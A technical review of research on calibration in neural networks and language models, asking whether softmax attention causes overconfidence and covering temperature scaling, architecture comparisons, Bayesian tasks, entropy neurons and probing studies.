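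Li and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads in one middle layer, which could hide a stronger relationship in particular heads. But *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar result on TruthfulQA, where output entropy occasionally spiked while attention entropy stayed fairly steady. Wrong answers usually had higher output entropy.

### Correcting the output temperature

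Temperature scaling works directly on the logits. Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made it the standard simple fix. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a common way to choose the temperature, which is to try different values on a separate set of examples and keep the one with the lowest ECE.

A single fitted temperature can be enough to calibrate a model. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), a temperature fitted on 5,000 examples gave an image classifier an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011, about the same as two more elaborate methods. With only 250 examples to fit on, the single temperature did better, with an ECE of 0.024 against about 0.035 for the other two methods.

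The right temperature depends on the data as well as the network. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found that a single temperature made BERT and RoBERTa much better calibrated on data like their training data. Of three datasets from other sources, two needed higher temperatures than the third.

A single temperature can also be too crude for language models. Xie and colleagues argue that few tokens in most text carry facts or answers, so a temperature fitted to all tokens may leave the model overconfident on those few. Their method instead sets each token's temperature from the network's final internal vector. These are the ECEs on MMLU exam questions and TriviaQA trivia questions.

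| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

Part of the improvement comes from a different loss, which trains the temperature towards equal probabilities for all tokens when the model's top token is wrong. On the exam questions, the per-token method had an ECE of 0.226 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.125 with the new loss. Choosing a temperature for each token therefore accounts for about 0.044 of the 0.145 improvement over a single temperature fitted with cross-entropy, and the new loss accounts for the other 0.101.

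When a single temperature repairs a model's calibration, the ranking of the answers was intact and the logits were wrong mainly in their overall scale. But we can't tell from the repair what set that scale. Suppose a model gives A 94.1 percent when the correct figure is 80. Two heads that read the same clue could cause this if each adds log 4 to A's logit. Preference tuning with β equal to 1 could also cause it by squaring the odds of a model that started at 80 percent. An output temperature of 2 repairs both models exactly. Kadavath and colleagues' repair of their RLHF models therefore fits several explanations.

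A failed repair doesn't identify the cause either, because both overlapping evidence and preference tuning can affect some answers more than others.

### Changing the attention temperature

A direct test would vary the attention temperature and measure the output's calibration. Hossain and colleagues did something close to this when they raised the attention temperature for unstable tokens in BERT classifiers, but calibration was slightly worse than with their random passes alone.

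Two other studies examine prediction error, so neither can show whether confidence matched accuracy. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found that attention became more concentrated when the input differed from the training data. If this concentration were causing the errors on such inputs, flattening the attention weights should have helped, but it did not restore performance, whether the researchers did it after training or trained a new model with a higher attention temperature. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a temperature that reduces error in a simplified regression model, and describes its extension to language models as preliminary.

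Prompt length can affect calibration without dispersion. In the linear-attention model of *In-context classification*, the noise from limited examples shrinks as the prompt gets longer, while training fixes the scale of the signal. Suppose the correct logit has variance 1, the model multiplies it by 0.5, and the noise has variance 0.25 at the training length. At that length, a label the model gives 88 percent probability is correct about 86 percent of the time. With a quarter as many examples, this falls to about 67 percent, and with four times as many, it rises to about 96 percent. This model is overconfident on short prompts and underconfident on long ones. The researchers caution that the effect of length probably depends on how linear attention averages its inputs, so softmax attention may behave differently.

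*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that language models keep expressing high confidence in long conversations while their access to earlier text gets worse. It attributes this partly to attention, citing evidence that models retrieve information less well from the middle of a long text. High confidence combined with worse access would mean overconfidence, as in the example with one a among many b's. But evidence of poor retrieval isn't enough to show overconfidence, because confidence could fall along with accuracy.

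*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured calibration as answers got longer. The ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. ECE does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, and the model was also building on its own earlier mistakes. Growing certainty also seems an unlikely cause, since *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that predictions become more spread out as generated text gets longer.

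To separate dispersion from these other effects, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt, then repeat them with attention scores scaled up to offset the added length. If dispersion causes the overconfidence, scaling should reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy most in the longest prompts. If scaling raises confidence and accuracy equally, it has improved retrieval without reducing overconfidence.

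## Whether replacing softmax attention changes calibration

Removing softmax from attention is a more direct test than changing the attention temperature, which leaves softmax in place. If softmax attention inflates confidence, models without it should be better calibrated when everything else is the same. Few published comparisons remove softmax and keep everything else the same. Some compare whole architectures that differ in many ways, and others change attention but keep its softmax.

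### Recurrent networks and transformers in translation

All six translation systems that Kumar and Sarawagi measured used softmax attention, so the study doesn't test whether replacing it changes calibration. The transformer was slightly underconfident, and the other five systems were overconfident. Those five used softmax attention to pick out relevant words in the source sentence, but they were built on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one token at a time and update a running summary.

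Kumar and Sarawagi attribute the transformer's lower confidence to label smoothing, which set the training target for the correct token at 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over the vocabulary. With a large vocabulary, a model minimizes this loss by predicting about 0.9 times a likely token's true probability. It would give 72 percent to a token that comes next 80 percent of the time, so even a perfectly trained model would be underconfident, whatever its architecture.

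The recurrent systems' confidence could be far from their accuracy. In its most confident group of predictions, the English–Vietnamese system averaged 98 percent confidence but was right only 82 percent of the time. The researchers gave the systems the correct earlier words at every step, so the systems' own earlier mistakes cannot explain the gap.

One cause of miscalibration was the token that marks the end of a sentence. When one English–German system predicted this token with 90 to 95 percent confidence, it was right only 60 percent of the time. Kumar and Sarawagi suggest that the networks had too little information about whether they had translated the whole sentence.

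The researchers also suspected that attention uncertainty contributed to miscalibration. In four of the five recurrent systems, calibration error was higher when attention was more spread out, rising from 9.0 to 13.0 percent in the English–Vietnamese system. In the fifth, overall calibration error fell from 3.8 to 2.3 percent, rising only among predictions with more than 80 percent confidence. Difficult source text could cause both spread-out attention and miscalibration, so the correlation does not show that averaging the inputs caused the miscalibration. The researchers left the transformer out of this analysis because it was unclear how to measure attention uncertainty across several heads.

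Their correction sets a temperature for each token based on the attention entropy, the token's log probability and how much of the source sentence has received attention. This improved calibration, which suggests that the attention weights contained information about confidence that the output did not fully reflect. But because the correction combines several signals, the improvement does not show how much attention entropy contributed.

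### Image classifiers with and without attention

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers. Three of the model families are especially useful here because they were all pretrained on large labelled datasets and then fine-tuned. The vision transformer (ViT) uses softmax attention between image patches. MLP-Mixer has no attention and combines patches with learned weights. BiT is a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring parts of the image.

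ViT and MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, were both among the best calibrated model families, before and after temperature scaling. This suggests that softmax attention doesn't strongly inflate confidence, since if it did, ViT should be worse calibrated than MLP-Mixer. Both families' calibration also held up better than other families' on corrupted images. At any given accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, a convolutional family.

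Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between model families. After temperature scaling, one BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is probably a major influence on calibration, and they speculate that avoiding convolution helps.

A classifier can be well calibrated with or without softmax attention. Comparing ViT with MLP-Mixer cannot rule out a small effect from attention, because the two models also differ in other ways.

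Most of the classifiers, from families with and without attention, were slightly overconfident on ordinary images and more so on corrupted ones. The exception was a family trained with label smoothing, which was underconfident on ordinary images. Its calibration could improve as the images became more corrupted, because its low confidence offset the usual increase in overconfidence.

Minderer and colleagues then trained one network with different amounts of label smoothing. The smoothed versions had lower ECE than the unsmoothed one before temperature scaling, but higher ECE after it. Smoothing had mainly lowered confidence across all predictions, much as a higher output temperature would. Researchers comparing a smoothed softmax model with an unsmoothed alternative could easily mistake this effect of smoothing for an effect of attention.

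### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that some networks without attention become almost certain on extreme inputs. A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero between its layers. This divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one the logits are a linear function of the input x:

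$$f(x)=Vx+a$$

Now multiply x by a growing number t. From some point on, tx stays in a single region, and the difference between the logits of classes k and r is

$$f_k(tx)-f_r(tx)=t\,(v_k-v_r)\cdot x+(a_k-a_r)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of V for class k. Unless two rows are identical, this difference grows without limit for almost every x, so the confidence in one class approaches 100 percent. Suppose there are two classes with equal constants, and the difference grows by 0.2 for each unit of t. Confidence is 88 percent at t = 10 and 99.995 percent at t = 50. A higher output temperature only postpones this. At a temperature of 5, the network reaches the same confidence five times as far out.

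The result depends on the kind of network. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, which respond to the distance between an input and stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. Both kinds of network end in a softmax, so an output softmax alone doesn't force high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Training can also reduce overconfidence without a change in architecture. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalized confident answers on them and on the most confidently classified image near each one. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and lowered it on unrelated image datasets, while test error on the original task stayed similar.

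The theorem shows that a network without attention can be confident far from its data, so finding the same behaviour in a transformer does not show that softmax attention is the cause. The theorem does not apply directly even to images, because it needs inputs of unlimited size and pixel values have a fixed range. It also does not carry over to most language models, because they rescale the final vector before computing the logits, which limits how large the logits can get.

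### Attention based on distance

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, blame the dot product that produces the attention scores. They want a network h to satisfy

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

for any two inputs x and x′. The upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the output. The lower limit stops the network from mapping an unfamiliar input to nearly the same vector as a familiar one, in which case it would answer both with the same confidence.

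Dot-product attention has no upper limit $L_2$ that holds for all inputs. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10, and the attention scores are the products of these values. The first token's scores are all 0, so it attends equally to all three tokens and its output is 0. If its value moves slightly away from 0, attention shifts from one of the other tokens to the other, and the output changes about 67 times as much as the value did. If the other two values are 100 and −100, the output changes about 6,667 times as much. Most transformers normalize vectors just before attention, which limits their size, but the magnification can still be large.

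Ye and colleagues replace the dot product with a scaled squared distance:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\alpha\,\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_m\|x_m\|}$$

Here $\|Q\|_F$ is the overall size of the query matrix, $\max_m\|x_m\|$ is the length of the longest input vector, and α is a constant the experimenter chooses. A softmax then turns these scores into weights, as usual.

Expanding the square shows how little the new function changes:

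$$-\|q-k\|^2=2\,q\cdot k-\|q\|^2-\|k\|^2$$

The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it, leaving the dot product with a penalty for long keys and a divisor, or temperature, that depends on the size of the input. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so for a given divisor, squared distances of 1 and 2 produce the same weights as squared distances of 101 and 102. Overall distance can affect the weights only through the divisor, which grows as the queries get longer and so flattens the weights.

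The most useful experiment compared models that differed only in their attention module and had about 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories.

| Attention score | ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.066 | 0.580 |
| Squared distance | 0.048 | 0.582 |
| Scaled cosine similarity | 0.028 | 0.626 |
| Squared distance with the new scaling | 0.018 | 0.538 |

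Accuracy cannot explain these differences, so the design of attention seems to affect calibration. But all four versions use softmax, so the experiment does not test the effect of removing it. The best version achieves a low ECE while still using softmax.

Ye and colleagues report the best test result that each version reached during training, which makes all four look better than they would in use. ECE doesn't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. Cosine similarity had a lower ECE than the dot product but a higher log loss, so its probabilities were worse overall. The new scaling may work by shrinking the logits. If so, fitting an output temperature to the dot-product model might help as much.

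The headline comparison is weaker evidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.085 for an ordinary network to 0.018, but accuracy also rose from 79.8 to 85.2 percent, and the figures for the ordinary network came from an earlier paper that used a different backbone.

### Pushing heads apart

The argument from convexity is strongest when several heads use the same evidence, because the network may then count it more than once. In *Repulsive Attention*, An, Lyu and colleagues (2020) trained heads to differ from one another, and they illustrate the problem with a four-star restaurant review. Nearly all of the 30 heads in an ordinary model focused on the word "amazing", while the heads in their model also focused on "downfall" and the remark that the service was "passing".

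Their method changes only how training updates the heads. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of head i, M the number of heads and U the training loss. Each head moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\kappa_{ij}\left[-\nabla U(\theta_j)+\frac{2}{h}(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right],\qquad \kappa_{ij}=e^{-\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2/h}$$

where $\nabla U(\theta_j)$ is the gradient of the loss for head j and h sets how close two heads must be to affect each other. The first term reduces the loss, and similar heads share their gradients. The second pushes each head away from the others, and fades once they are far apart.

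An and colleagues measured calibration on SNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Besides ECE, they used an overconfidence error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{OE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr)$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, its overconfidence error is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. An underconfident model scores zero. The ordinary model was overconfident, and the repulsive model had much lower values on both measures. In a separate test, after training on restaurant reviews, the repulsive model was also less confident than the ordinary one on unrelated tweets.

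Accuracy on SNLI rose from 83.8 percent to between 84.6 and 84.8, depending on the version of the method. If average confidence had stayed the same, this gain would have reduced overconfidence by only about one percentage point. The method kept softmax, so much of this model's overconfidence could be avoided without replacing it. The model was an LSTM with attention on top, so the result may not apply to transformers.

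It's also unclear whether less double counting caused the improvement. An and colleagues derive their update from a Bayesian method that treats the heads as samples from a distribution of plausible settings, so the update could instead be acting as general regularization. An older penalty on similar heads raised the average distance between their outputs on SNLI from 1.29 to 1.61, close to the 1.69 of one version of the repulsive update. If diversity among heads is the cause, the older penalty should improve calibration almost as much, but the SNLI calibration test didn't include it.

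### State-space models and sigmoid attention

A state-space model such as Mamba updates a running summary at each token, so it has no attention weights to normalize. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compares such models with vision transformers and convolutional networks on measures that include ECE. The models also differ in accuracy and training, so any difference in calibration could come from something other than attention. On ordinary images, the smallest ViT was 75.4 percent accurate and the smallest pure state-space model was 82.3 percent accurate. The largest ViT had extra pretraining on a bigger dataset.

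*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested models on an artificial task with a known ideal answer. Mamba, which has no attention, had an average error of 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer. But an LSTM, which also has no attention, failed to track the changing probabilities.

Sigmoid attention allows a closer comparison, because it changes only how scores become weights. A common form is

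$$a_j=\sigma(s_j-\log n)$$

where n is the number of positions and σ is the logistic function. Each weight depends only on its own score, so the weights need not sum to one. Four scores of −5 give a total weight of 0.007, and four scores of +5 give 3.9.

Two comparisons of sigmoid and softmax attention report performance and speed, but not calibration. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) found that sigmoid attention matches softmax in language, vision and speech if the attention outputs aren't too large at the start of training. In *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025), a sigmoid language model scored 60.1 percent on easy science questions, compared with 59.8 percent for softmax, and 55.0 percent on questions about everyday physical reasoning, compared with 57.1 percent for softmax.

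Studies that did examine confidence have other gaps. *In-context classification* checked calibration only for linear attention, the Credal Transformer had no softmax baseline, and Mahfoozi and colleagues added random sampling when they replaced softmax. No published study appears to have trained matched language models with and without softmax attention and compared their calibration.

### An experiment that would isolate softmax

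The experiment should train new models, because the rest of a trained transformer has adapted to softmax attention and replacing it would damage the model. Three versions would be enough to start with. The first uses softmax attention and the second uses sigmoid attention. The third divides each sigmoid weight by the sum of the sigmoid weights, which normalizes them without softmax's exponential. All three keep the same output softmax.

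The experimenters need to train each version on the same data in the same order, with the same number of parameters and no label smoothing. They should tune the learning rate separately for each version, with equal effort, since the best setting for softmax may not suit sigmoid attention. They should also repeat each run several times, because results varied between runs in Wang's study of sink terms.

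Accuracy may still differ between versions. Training length matters too. Minderer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made one large BiT model more accurate but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Saving several checkpoints from each run would allow versions to be compared at equal accuracy.

The main measure should be average confidence minus accuracy, both overall and at each level of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and its sampling error depends on accuracy. For example, if two models are perfectly calibrated and each bin holds 100 answers, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.040 for a model that is always 50 percent confident and about 0.017 for one that is always 95 percent confident. Chance does not bias average confidence minus accuracy in this way. With 10,000 questions and an accuracy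 near 70 percent, its standard error is at most about half a percentage point, so the test could detect a 2-point difference between models.

Ordinary factual questions may show little difference, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that softmax base models are already well calibrated on them. The experiment should therefore also control how strong the evidence is. One way is to fine-tune every version on invented yes-or-no facts, reported by sources that are right 70 percent of the time. A prompt with no relevant report justifies 50 percent confidence, one report justifies 70 percent, four copies of that report still justify 70 percent, and four independent reports that agree justify 97 percent.

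Sigmoid attention could do worse than softmax on the copies. Suppose a head attends only to these reports, and each report's value vector raises the logit of "yes" by 1 at full attention weight. Softmax averages the value vectors, so the model is 73 percent confident whether it sees one report or four. If sigmoid attention gives each report a weight of 0.5, confidence rises from 62 percent with one report to 88 percent with four, even if the four are copies. Later layers could correct the confidence in either model, and the experiment would measure how well they do.

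Fitting one output temperature to each model on a separate set of questions would then show whether any remaining difference depends on the evidence or only on the overall size of the logits.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Softmax is more overconfident everywhere, and one temperature removes the difference | Softmax attention inflates the logits in general |
| Softmax is more overconfident only when evidence is weak, and the difference survives a fitted temperature | Softmax attention hides the strength of the evidence |
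| Normalized sigmoid behaves like softmax, and plain sigmoid does not | Normalization is the cause, not the exponential |
| Plain sigmoid is more overconfident on copies | Removing normalization makes double counting worse |
| All versions are equally overconfident | The cause lies outside the choice of attention weights |

Finally, the experimenters should give the original base models the same preference tuning and measure their calibration again, to test whether the tuning increases overconfidence more in models with softmax attention.

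## Whether a softmax transformer can hold the right confidence, and where it is set

Nobody knows how much softmax attention adds to overconfidence in practice, because there is no matched comparison of softmax and non-softmax language models. It is easier to test the stronger claim that softmax attention makes inflated confidence unavoidable. Researchers can train a softmax transformer on artificial tasks where they can calculate the correct probability, and the claim is false if the model gives that probability on each input. If the architecture allows correct confidence, it also matters which parts of a trained model set its confidence.

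### Tasks with a known correct probability

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers on data drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions for which the exact Bayesian prediction has a formula. Each training example gave some observed points D of one random function and asked for its value y at a new point x. The network spread its probability over a set of bins and trained on log loss. If p is the exact prediction and q the network's, the average loss is

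$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[H(p)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The network cannot change H(p), the entropy of the exact prediction. KL measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss is lowest when the network gives the exact Bayesian answer. This holds for any architecture, but a particular network may be unable to reach the minimum.

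The transformer's average predictions and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and the match improved as the transformer trained on more datasets.

A Gaussian process is nearly certain close to the observed points and uncertain far from them, so the correct confidence depends on the distance between the query and its nearest matches. The network's intervals had the right width, so it must have kept information about that distance by some route other than softmax attention, whose normalization is supposed to hide it.

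One task in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* tests next-token predictions on sequences that each reveal a random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, and the correct prediction gives each a 20 percent probability. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ mappings, so a model can't memorize them. The paper measures error as the average absolute difference between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the correct prediction, which is 2.32 bits when five outputs remain.

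A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average error in entropy of 0.003 bits. Small errors barely change entropy when the correct distribution is flat, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. The probability the model gave each answer was off by less than 3 percentage points on average. When an input was repeated after the sequence had shown its output, the model was almost completely certain of the answer, as it should have been.

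In another task, a process moves at random between five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 0.0125 on sequences 1.5 times as long, and 0.029 on sequences 2.5 times as long.

The researchers also compared architectures, adding a task in which the model has to recall the partner of a given symbol.

| Network | Error on mappings (bits) | Error on hidden states (bits) | Recall accuracy |
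|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward only | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mamba's lead on hidden states is weak evidence about attention. The transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of the separately trained transformer above, though the two were almost the same size, so training details mattered far more than the difference between Mamba and the transformer. The models with large errors were the LSTM and the feed-forward network, which have no attention.

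Confidence was worse in a further test, which used a transformer trained without attention in its top two layers. Its error on hidden states was 0.0016 bits at the training length, 0.56 at 1.5 times that length and 1.79 at 2.5 times. The entropy of a prediction over five symbols can't exceed 2.32 bits, so the model's uncertainty at the longest length was nearly meaningless.

The researchers fitted linear classifiers, called probes, that read the correct entropy from the full model's residual stream. The feed-forward layers improved the probes' accuracy the most, which suggests that attention retrieves the relevant information and the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. A probe shows only that information is easy to read, so this account of the layers' roles is less certain than the effect of removing attention.

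*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of statistical models. Together these results refute the claim that softmax attention makes inflated confidence unavoidable, even under the strict Bayesian definition of overconfidence. But the networks were small, and they had practically unlimited training data from the same distribution as the test. For rare facts, language models have neither that much data nor training data that matches the test distribution.

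### A consistency test for language models

Researchers can't calculate the exact Bayesian answer for ordinary text, but they can test whether a language model's predictions fit together as Bayesian ones must. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. For observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and any later step k,

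$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

The model generates some imaginary tosses, then predicts again as if they were real. On average, its prediction should not change, because the tosses it generated contain no new evidence.

Laplace's rule of succession passes this test. After three heads in three tosses, it gives heads a probability of 80 percent. If the next imaginary toss is heads, the prediction rises to 83.3 percent, and if it is tails, it falls to 66.7 percent. The weighted average is 0.8 × 83.3 + 0.2 × 66.7, which is 80 percent again. A model that moved from 80 percent to 90 after heads and 70 after tails would average 86 percent, so it would have gained six points of confidence from its own output.

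Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100, models left that range more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

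Some failure on long continuations is unsurprising. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance p of going wrong at each step has a $1-(1-p)^m$ chance of going wrong at least once in m steps. If p is 1 percent, that chance is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin tosses.

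The test does not measure overconfidence, because a model that always gave heads a 99 percent probability would pass even if the coin were fair, and a model that fails may be drifting towards too little confidence. Falck and colleagues also compared how quickly uncertainty fell as the models saw more tosses, and found GPT-3.5 overconfident when it had seen only a few. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral were closer to the Bayesian rate. All three are softmax transformers, so softmax attention alone doesn't explain the difference.

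Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, address a related objection, that reordering the same examples changes a transformer's predictions. They found that predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequency. The margin was widest with few examples, when the observed frequency is most misleading. They traced the order effects to positional encoding, the information about each token's position, by altering token positions and training models with different position codes. Müller and colleagues left positional encoding out of their model, so its predictions don't depend on the order of the data.

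Training can also reduce the violations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned language models with a loss that penalizes this kind of drift, and violations fell sharply on every dataset and base model it tested. The architecture evidently allows much more consistent predictions than ordinary training produces.

### Neurons that scale down the logits

A trained language model has parts that lower its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies some of these, called entropy neurons. They are a few units in the last feed-forward layer that have large output weights but barely affect any logit directly.

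They work through the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before a matrix W turns it into logits. Let x be the residual stream without the neuron and v the vector the neuron adds. Suppose v is perpendicular to x and lies in a direction that W ignores, so that Wv is zero. Leaving out constants, the logits change from $Wx/\|x\|$ to

$$\frac{W(x+v)}{\|x+v\|}=\frac{Wx}{\|x\|}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\|v\|^2/\|x\|^2}}$$

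The neuron adds nothing to the numerator but increases the denominator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. That factor is an output temperature, which the network sets separately for each token. If v is as long as x, the temperature is 1.41, and a 90 percent probability for one of two tokens falls to 83 percent.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the normalization scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

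The argument from convexity is incomplete because it accounts for confidence only through the sum of the components' logits. An entropy neuron appears to contribute nothing to that sum, yet it lowers the confidence of the output.

One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also tested it on repeated text, where a model can usually copy what came before. They gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and, during the repeat, held the neuron at its average activation from the first pass. Output entropy fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming much more certain.

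Attention supplies the signal that activates the neuron. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When the researchers forced one such head to attend only to the first token, which in effect switches it off, the neuron's activity dropped substantially. Switching off two more heads brought the activity close to its level on unrepeated text. In this case, attention detects the repetition, a feed-forward neuron responds to it, and the final normalization turns that response into lower confidence.

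Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly and move the prediction towards or away from overall word frequencies. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble those frequencies.

These interventions show that the output stage can correct inflated logits without any change to attention. The researchers measured entropy and loss, not the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the results don't show how much of a model's calibration depends on these neurons.

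### Calibration from layer to layer

Entropy neurons act at the end of the network, but the confidence they adjust builds up over many layers. The logit lens estimates confidence at an intermediate layer by passing its residual stream $h_\ell$ directly to the output stage:

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\bigl(W\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

LN is the final normalization. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used this approach and found that calibration changes with depth and that late layers correct it. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies the same method to models that classify news as real or fake. It reports that only the upper layers give informative readings, because in the middle layers the most probable token is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter.

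Entropy neurons could explain a late correction, but the logit lens can't show whether they cause it, because it measures only the combined effect of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts.

Information about whether an answer will be right appears earlier. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on every layer of a 36-layer forecasting model to predict whether its forecasts would come true. Probes on layers 19 to 24 predicted this best. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, had an AUC of about 0.76.

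Two kinds of probe that read the same internal vectors separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was much better calibrated. A model could likewise contain good information about how likely it is to be right and still convert it into a probability that is too high.

*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) found signs that a model's internal activity contains information about its errors that the output doesn't fully reflect. On questions about birthplaces, classifiers that read the last layer of Falcon-40B predicted errors with an AUC of 0.81 from attention and 0.76 from feed-forward activity. The output probabilities were slightly less informative. These results are correlations, so they don't show that either attention or feed-forward activity causes overconfidence.

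Post-training changes both the final probabilities and the layers before them. *DiCal* (2026) attributes overconfidence in post-trained models to both changes and locates the layer where a post-trained model's predictions diverge most from those of its base model. Its method still corrects the model with a single output temperature.

### Circuits behind high stated confidence

A model states its confidence in a separate step, in which it reads its own answer and writes a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make this number too high in two instruction-tuned models, one Qwen and one Llama, each with 3 billion parameters.

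They asked each model a factual question and then asked for its confidence from 0 to 99. As an internal measure of confidence, they took the average logit of high numbers, such as 85, minus the average logit of low ones, such as 15. They then replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and changed nothing else. They focused on cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, which meant the model favoured its own wrong answer over the correct one.

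Tracing the difference led mostly to the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nearly all the important components were feed-forward blocks. In Llama, an attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect, followed by a feed-forward block and another head. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high numbers.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the ten most important components while the models stated their confidence. They either replaced each component's output with a fixed average (ablation) or shifted it by an adjustable amount (steering). The Brier score in this table is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

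| Model on PopQA questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, steering at 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama, steering at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |

These components clearly affect stated confidence. But for Llama, ablation gave a lower ECE but a worse Brier score than steering, which means stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. A model that is right 20 percent of the time and always states 20 percent would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. So much of the improvement may have come from lowering confidence on all answers.

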